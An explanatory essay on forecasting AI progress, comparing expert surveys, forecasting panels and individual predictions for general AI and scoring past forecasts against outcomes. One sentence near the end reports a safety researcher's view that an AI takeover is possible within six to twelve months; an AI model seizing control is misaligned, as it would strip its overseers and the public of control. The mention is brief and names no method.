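A forecaster can also give an early date a serious chance without predicting it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives less than 50 per cent to AI that can take over AI research in 2027, "but not so far under". He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence no significant chance of arriving that year, but he also warns against plans that fail if it takes longer.

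Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more sceptical. He argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, and that a shortage of data from other fields might delay the next step, to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Someone who gave automated AI research a 60 per cent chance in 2027, and the next step a 50 per cent chance of following within the year, would give both together a 30 per cent chance. That person would not expect superintelligence in 2027 but would not be ruling it out.

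### What a single year hides

Ord argues that no single number sums up a timeline like Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo thought the event probably would not have happened by the year he considered most likely. His median in early 2026 was four years away, and Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean about three to five. Ord adds that people tend to treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

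*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. According to an accompanying blog post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been "annoying". In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord expects some people to call the scenario discredited if 2027 passes without superhuman AI.

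Headlines often pick out the early edge of a distribution. In its headline, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) states that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A forecaster who put the probability of arrival next year at 10 per cent could agree with that, and so could one who put it at 60 per cent. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 would have supported a similar headline, but also one stating that such AI might not arrive until after 2050. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from this kind of selection. One person stresses that AI could transform the world in a few years, another that it will more likely take ten or twenty, and Ord's own distribution is consistent with both claims.

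Adamczewski recommends always giving at least two points. His suggested summary of the 2023 survey combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and gives full automation a 20 per cent chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This shows the uncertainty in the combined forecast, but not how much the experts disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance below 1 per cent and another quarter put it above 60 per cent.

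## How accurate forecasts of AI abilities have been over one to ten years

Enough AI forecasts have passed their target dates to check whether progress is more predictable over ten years than over longer periods. Even for single, well-defined abilities, informed people have made forecasts that were decades too early or too late.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Simon had delivered the text as a speech in November 1957, so the ten years ended in 1967.

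Both men were pioneers of AI, and they reasoned from existing programs. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) mention one program that played a fair game of checkers, several that knew the rudiments of chess, and one that the two men had helped create, which found proofs of theorems. Chess is also a very narrow ability. Yet Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline and with vastly more computing power. The early chess programs showed that the task was possible but gave little idea of how much computing power it would take.

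It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true, because people can disagree about which theorems are important. The AI proofs of 2026 are important by any standard, and they came nearly sixty years after the deadline.

Simon never thought he had been wrong. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an exchange of emails, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. That is defensible if only the direction of progress matters, but the predictions would have misled anyone who relied on the 1967 date.

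### The milestones of 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year. The table shows when the researchers thought seven of the milestones would be as likely as not to be feasible. The outcomes follow Scott Alexander's judgement, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), of which milestones had been reached by early 2023.

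| Milestone | Even chance by about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by early 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by early 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2024 | 2022 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 2024 | 2021 |
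| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 |
| Explain its own moves in a game to a layman | 2026 | 2022 |

Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones for AI Impacts. He judged that 10 had happened by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The researchers scored 0.21, where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything that much sooner.

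The researchers got the overall pace about right but were less accurate about which abilities would come first. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers still had some idea of the order, since randomly swapping their dates between milestones worsened the score to 0.31.

Some of this success depends on which survey answers are used. Alexander was astonished that the researchers had picked the right year, 2023, for AI to write school essays. That was the median answer when Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which success would be as likely as not. They also asked for the probability of success by fixed years, and those answers gave later dates. Combining the two kinds of answer gives 2026.

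Forecasts in a 2022 repeat of the survey were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the new panel expected, and the panel had given eight of them less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so early. It forecast 2027 for poker, which Alexander counts as achieved in 2019. ChatGPT met five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years.

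Alexander suspects that researchers tend to name a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a fairly hard problem, regardless of the current year. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date for a milestone moved three years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks compared, despite six or seven years of rapid progress. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky that the numbers of years its members usually name were close to the actual ones.

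### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. AI Digest (2025) ran a survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with the actual outcomes.

| Test | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
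| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but some respondents answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which scored 24 per cent. Before the announcement, the median respondent expected a lower score than that by the end of 2025. People who answered afterwards gave much higher figures.

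The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, a hacking test, partly because respondents were given an outdated record. AI Digest told them it was 35 per cent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 per cent. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, to 62 per cent, but the actual result was 82 per cent. The same gain from the correct starting point would have given 72 per cent, still 10 points too low. Some respondents had also assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on such a test.

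AI Digest recruited the respondents largely through its own followers, so they were not typical of the public. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their forecasts were too high on only one of the five tests, though a group with such views might have been expected to overshoot on all of them. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think general AI is far off, because the scores may be a poor measure of what remains to be done.

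The same forecasters were less accurate on questions other than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

### Task length and the expert panel

METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A length of three hours at 80 per cent success means, roughly, that the AI succeeds four times in five on tasks that would take such a person three hours.

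When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, METR's record time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, meaning that the leading model could complete tasks that take humans 1.5 hours about 80 per cent of the time. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that experts and superforecasters had expected over eight months was therefore reported in less than three weeks. The timing of publication explains some of that speed, since the record changes only when METR tests a new model.

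The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for eight-hour tasks, while the superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so the experts' date implies a sharp slowdown.

The length of tasks AI can complete is an unreliable guide to larger developments. Lifland and colleagues used it to forecast the automation of coding, but by August 2026 they thought the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long the tasks would have to be before a company could do without its programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

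### Todd's scoring of experts, the public and company leaders

The widest comparison of forecasters is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own forecasts alongside other people's. He was more bullish than most of the panel, and had expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23 per cent for the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

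Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd did better on task length, forecasting six hours for the end of the year. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. The ranking of experts and superforecasters is based on their numerical answers to the same questions. The company leaders were not on the panel, so Todd ranked them by his own judgement of their public statements, and the result depends on which statements he had in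 mind.

### Mathematics arrives decades early

The largest error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

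Other forecasters were less pessimistic but still underestimated the pace of progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and the least optimistic quarter at 30 per cent. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

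The first solution came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down by developing a singularity in finite time. An unreleased OpenAI system proved that it can. OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

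According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI began running its model on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of them. It used up to 10,000 AI agents at once for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said afterwards. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using AI tools from both companies. He said OpenAI had started only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of that work before it was made public.

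Ten weeks later, on 20 November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude was released. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

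The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too much for anyone to read. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking it on the University of Waterloo's computers. He compiled every file, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran Lean's own checker on every file. He then ran a second, independently written checker on the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems. All four checks finished without errors the day after the release.

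Both proofs came within two years of a survey whose median date was thirty years away. A researcher with a median of 2054 who thought the chance was the same every year would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 4 per cent. The result would have surprised them, but one event cannot show that the whole distribution was wrong. However, the researchers surveyed in 2016 had made a similar error. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2050, and to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals in about 2060.

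### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes some of his forecasting errors to uncertainty about which of two trends would hold. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the older one. He often forecast the midpoint, which is a reasonable hedge for a single number but was a rate of progress that neither trend implied. He also gave too little weight to the chance of a further speed-up.

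A second mistake was to assume that percentage scores rise in a straight line. Todd points out that if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 per cent in late November 2024 to 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025, or about 3 points a month. Another nine months at that rate would have given 67 per cent, but the actual score was 94 per cent. Projecting the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) gives a much closer estimate. The odds grew about 34-fold over the same 13 months, and nine more months at the same growth rate gives 89 per cent.

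This method can overshoot too. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast about 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified because scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The actual score was 81 per cent, and Epoch AI could not fully explain the shortfall.

Todd made a different kind of error about mathematics when he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Such a gap exists in people, since many contest winners never do important research. But AI reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath in the same month that it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The 2016 researchers were wrong about laundry and Angry Birds because they made the opposite assumption, that AI would learn early whatever people find easy. Both Todd and the researchers expected machines to learn tasks in order of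 how difficult people find them.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Many people have instead expected too much of AI. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata collects public predictions about AI each year and checks the old ones. Most of those about 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. In early 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. jessicata marked this prediction false, though commenters disagreed about how to measure it. One forecaster expected a score of 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2 per cent.

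In mathematics, Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. He was wrong, but his date was off by less than a year, compared with almost three decades for the median researcher.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports worse results. By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Musk's and Amodei's predictions and one that radiologists would be obsolete. But the site is meant to log "the loudest public predictions", and bold claims attract more attention than cautious ones. As jessicata notes about her own list, people who make notable predictions about the next year or two are more likely to expect something impressive.

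### Are the scored questions a fair sample?

Todd and jessicata reached nearly opposite conclusions about overlapping periods, mostly because they scored different kinds of forecasts. Panels answer questions that an organiser wrote in advance, usually about a number that someone already publishes, while public figures choose their own subjects and tend to talk about jobs, superintelligence and the end of programming.

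Forecasters have long underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that benchmark progress was faster than forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had predicted. A post that the journalist Kelsey Piper helped draft reports that language models surprised both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters in 2022 and 2023. But benchmarks are tidier than real work. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, which METR built to track the automation of AI research, has clear feedback and few tasks running in parallel, unlike real research on millions of lines of code.

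The benchmark results are also not fully independent. Epoch AI finds that models that score higher on one of its five tests tend to score higher on the others, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying ability. A single burst of progress after 2024 could therefore explain why results in mathematics, programming, task length and revenue all exceeded forecasts. Counting these as four separate failures would exaggerate how badly people forecast AI in general.

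The recent questions mostly leave out physical work. Grace and colleagues included laundry, Lego and a five-kilometre race for robots in 2016, and Levermore found slower progress than expected in areas including robotics. If AI Digest had asked about five household chores instead of five computer tests, its respondents might have looked much too optimistic.

Nearly all careful scoring of AI forecasts covers those made one or two years ahead. The ten-year examples are Simon and Newell's speech, which was badly wrong about chess, and the 2016 survey, whose first ten years ended only in mid-2026.

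## When experts expect human-level general AI, and how far to trust the dates

Surveys of AI experts have produced median dates for general AI that range from 2040 to 2164, and some well-known individuals now expect it within two or three years. Researchers can't check these dates until general AI arrives or the dates pass, whereas they can check a benchmark forecast after a year or two. For now, the main evidence for judging forecasts of general AI is who made them, how they made them, and how older forecasts turned out.

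### The main surveys

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports 170 answers from four groups, including people at conferences on general AI and some of the most cited researchers in the field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute put its question to a standing panel in April and May 2026.

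| Survey | Respondents | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
| | | FAOL | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| | | FAOL | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |
| | | FAOL | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | The institute's test for general AI, if a system passes it before 2100 | 2050 |
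| | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

Differing definitions explain some of the spread in dates. Müller and Bostrom used the least demanding definition and got the earliest date. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers every occupation, while the institute's test leaves out physical work.

The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved much earlier. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the date itself moved by only about two years. ChatGPT was then released, and in a survey about fifteen months after the 2022 one, the median date was 13 years earlier for HLMI and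 48 years earlier for full automation of labor (FAOL).

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their views in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so the institute's panel is a better guide to what experts think now.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked that panel how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance of level 9 or above, yet their answers about general AI imply only about a 20 per cent chance that it exists by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing a mean with a median. Beyond that, either many of the experts think AI can transform society without passing the institute's test for general AI,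 or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

### How answers become a date

AI Impacts asked each researcher for three numbers about each milestone. Half gave the number of years until the chance of reaching it would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10 years, 20 years and a longer period, which was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. The survey team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

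Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the raw 2023 answers, which Adamczewski sets out, researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance of HLMI gave a median of 20. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave a median of only 30 per cent for 20 years, and 50 per cent for 40 years. After Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves, the two groups' dates were 17 and 34 years away, or 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 lies between them, and would have been different if the team had given one form of the question to more people than the other.

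The team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. Its shape depends on only two numbers, so it usually cannot match all three answers. One researcher gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 per cent. Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly and found that the combined result barely changed.

The result does depend on whether the questions about tasks and occupations are kept separate, and on whether people's curves are combined by the mean or the median.

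| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only (FAOL), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled with equal weight, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These are Adamczewski's figures, and his 50 per cent date for occupations is six years earlier than the published 2116. The year 2843 comes from averaging the fitted curves. A sizeable minority of them still show a low probability of FAOL by 2500, which holds the mean down for centuries after most of the others are close to 100 per cent. A median isn't affected by how low those curves are.

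Pooling accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073, because Adamczewski's other changes barely affect the median year for each question. He argues for pooling because the two questions describe nearly the same event and readers will remember one number whatever the survey team does. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the rest gave neither. In 2022, AI Impacts also left the later FAOL answers out of its first summary, and acknowledged that this biased the result.

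The date 2073 is a compromise between two groups of answers decades apart, and it may describe hardly anyone's opinion. Adamczewski has some sympathy for the view that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable", because it depends so much on how the question is worded.

The institute's organisers sometimes ask panel members to predict what the panel itself will say, because nobody else will rule on whether AI progress has been "rapid". The average expert predicted that 23 per cent of panel members would choose the rapid scenario for 2030. An early summary, which Wladawsky-Berger repeats, misreported this as a 23 per cent chance of the scenario happening by then. The two are different, because an expert could be sure that exactly 23 per cent would choose the scenario, and therefore sure that most would not. The institute corrected its wording after a critic who writes as titotal helped to expose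 the error, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers expected full automation of labor (FAOL) more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is the strangest result in the surveys, because FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to the HLMI question, which asks about tasks, and 774 to the FAOL question, which asks about occupations, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap. The gap also appears when researchers are asked for probabilities instead of dates. Their median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 30 per cent for HLMI and 2 per cent for FAOL.

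RAND's explanation, that full automation of labor (FAOL) includes deployment, contradicts the survey's instruction to ignore adoption. Some respondents may have skimmed that instruction and pictured employers dismissing staff, but this would explain the gap between the forecasts for occupations and tasks only if they made that mistake much more often when asked about occupations.

Grace and colleagues also point out that they told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars and other disasters. By 2051 the average chance is a little over 50 per cent for tasks and 20 per cent for occupations. If disruption alone explained this gap, the researchers would have to believe there was about a 60 per cent chance of a disaster bad enough to prevent general AI by then. Very few people are that pessimistic, so disruption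 can explain only a small part of the gap.

A better explanation is the questions the FAOL group answered just beforehand. They had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last. Full automation cannot come before the last occupation is automated, so anyone who had just picked a very hard one already had a late date in mind. Nobody asked the HLMI group to look for the hardest task, so they may have thought of typical tasks and overlooked the word "every".

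If so, the FAOL group had thought harder about what "all" means, which is a reason to give the later date more weight than it gets in most citations. But respondents may also call an occupation hard to automate because customers want a human to do it, even though they were told to ignore that preference. AI Impacts could test these explanations by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the list of occupations, and asking others to name the hardest task before they answer about HLMI.

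The 2023 survey also provides a third estimate, based on how much of the way to human-level performance researchers said their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports 2047 less than the similar figures suggest, because each researcher described only one area, and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

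### Individual forecasts

Most prominent individual forecasts give earlier dates than the surveys. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general AI was about 50 years away in 2020 but had moved up to 2031 by the end of 2024. The site's definition requires a single system that can pass a long, adversarial Turing test, do well in exams across many subjects and assemble a model car. The model car requirement makes this definition more demanding than those behind many of the dates that company leaders give.

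Two founders of Google DeepMind have given dates in the past two months. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Unusually, he has kept to roughly the same date since 2011, when he gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. Demis Hassabis expects general AI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026), but his definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which most physicists could not have done.

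The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now gives some of the earliest dates. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave an even chance of this happening before 2029.

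Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach the new date. Projecting the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027. Projecting people's reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Anthropic's figures for how many of its research tasks AI has automated suggested late 2027. The group also reran its main model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, which gave February 2027.

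These dates agree more closely than they would if the evidence were independent, because the methods share much of their data. Several rely on METR's estimate, which centres on a doubling of Anthropic's pace, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4 per cent chance by November. When a careful model gives such low odds to something that is then measured, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model, published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and invited corrections.

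Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had erred the other way. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 per cent.

METR's report changed other people's minds too. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

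Ege Erdil's median date for the automation of remote work is 2045, which now counts as late. He expects AI to keep improving quickly but doubts that automated research can greatly accelerate progress by itself, because progress also depends on computing power and real-world data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has made a bet instead of forecasting a date. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight out of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries.

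### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Legg and Hassabis work for a company that needs investment and talented staff, and an early date helps attract both. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in frontier development, and the case for one is more urgent if superhuman researchers are a year away. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so his business would suggest an earlier date than the one he gives. Marcus has built a public reputation by pointing out the weaknesses of language models and has founded companies that took other approaches.

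Interests like these are a reason to check someone's argument, but they may result from the belief rather than cause it. Kokotajlo may want a pause because he expects superhuman AI soon. People who expected general AI early were also more likely to join an AI company.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that the company's own staff expect much faster progress than the American public does. Among the staff, 91 per cent expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. The staff may expect more partly because they work with the newest systems and know more about them. Part of the gap also reflects the work they do, because AI has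 advanced fastest in programming. The survey cannot separate these causes from wishful thinking, or from the tendency of people who already expect rapid progress to apply for jobs at Anthropic.

Selection also affects academic surveys. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people at conferences on general AI gave a median date of 2040, while highly cited researchers gave 2050. The combined median was 2040, largely because the first group supplied 72 of the 170 answers. In all three AI Impacts surveys that Grace and colleagues compare, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. The date therefore depends partly on which conferences the organisers choose and who publishes there.

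Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey did not reply. A reader's comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) puts the response rate at 15 per cent and suggests that people unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the traits they could look up for people who did not reply, but they could not look up those people's views on general AI.

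Critics have been harder on the survey's questions about human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained, among other things, that the scenarios did not make clear what the imagined AI could do. But the answers to those questions varied less with the wording than the dates did. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation asked about such outcomes in four ways in 2023, and the median was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but the dates for general AI are not even consistent. Changing the form of the question doubles the wait for HLMI, and changing "tasks" to "occupations" almost quadruples it.

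### What past predictions of general AI can show

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the best-known study of older predictions. It collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. The dates varied widely, and more than a third were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. People have often suspected that forecasters like this range because it is close enough to be interesting but far enough away that nobody will hold them to it.

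Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, a widely repeated finding that rests on a mistake. Katja Grace later noticed that their published data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one category. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it. Their study therefore does not show that expertise is useless here, though the disagreement and the cluster of dates do not depend on that column.

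Several famous predictions fit the cluster. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website, lists Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. Others fall outside the cluster. The site credits Marvin Minsky with saying in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, although Minsky disputed the quotation.

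Until general AI arrives, a list of failed forecasts can include only those that were too early. A prediction of general AI by 1985 failed in 1985, but a prediction made that year that it would take 200 years cannot fail until general AI arrives. The record may therefore make cautious forecasters look better than they deserve. If general AI arrives in 2030, many of their forecasts will prove wrong at once.

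The survey answers show signs of the same rough guessing. In 2016, as Grace and colleagues reported at the time, the median answers for FAOL were 50 years for a 10 per cent chance, 100 years for 50 per cent and 200 years for 90 per cent. Each number is double the one before, and no survey comes closer to the old hundred-year horizon. In 2023 the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. A forecast in round numbers can still be right, but a three-year difference between two panels, such as 2047 and 2050, probably means nothing.

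### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

With no results yet to check these forecasts against, one option is to trust the people who have done best on shorter forecasts. On that basis, Todd would favour AI experts over superforecasters, who underestimated recent progress more. Yet on the institute's panel, the superforecasters give a slightly earlier date for general AI. In the AI Digest survey, people with early and late dates for HLMI did about equally well. So far, we can infer little about who is right on general AI from how well people forecast the next year of progress.

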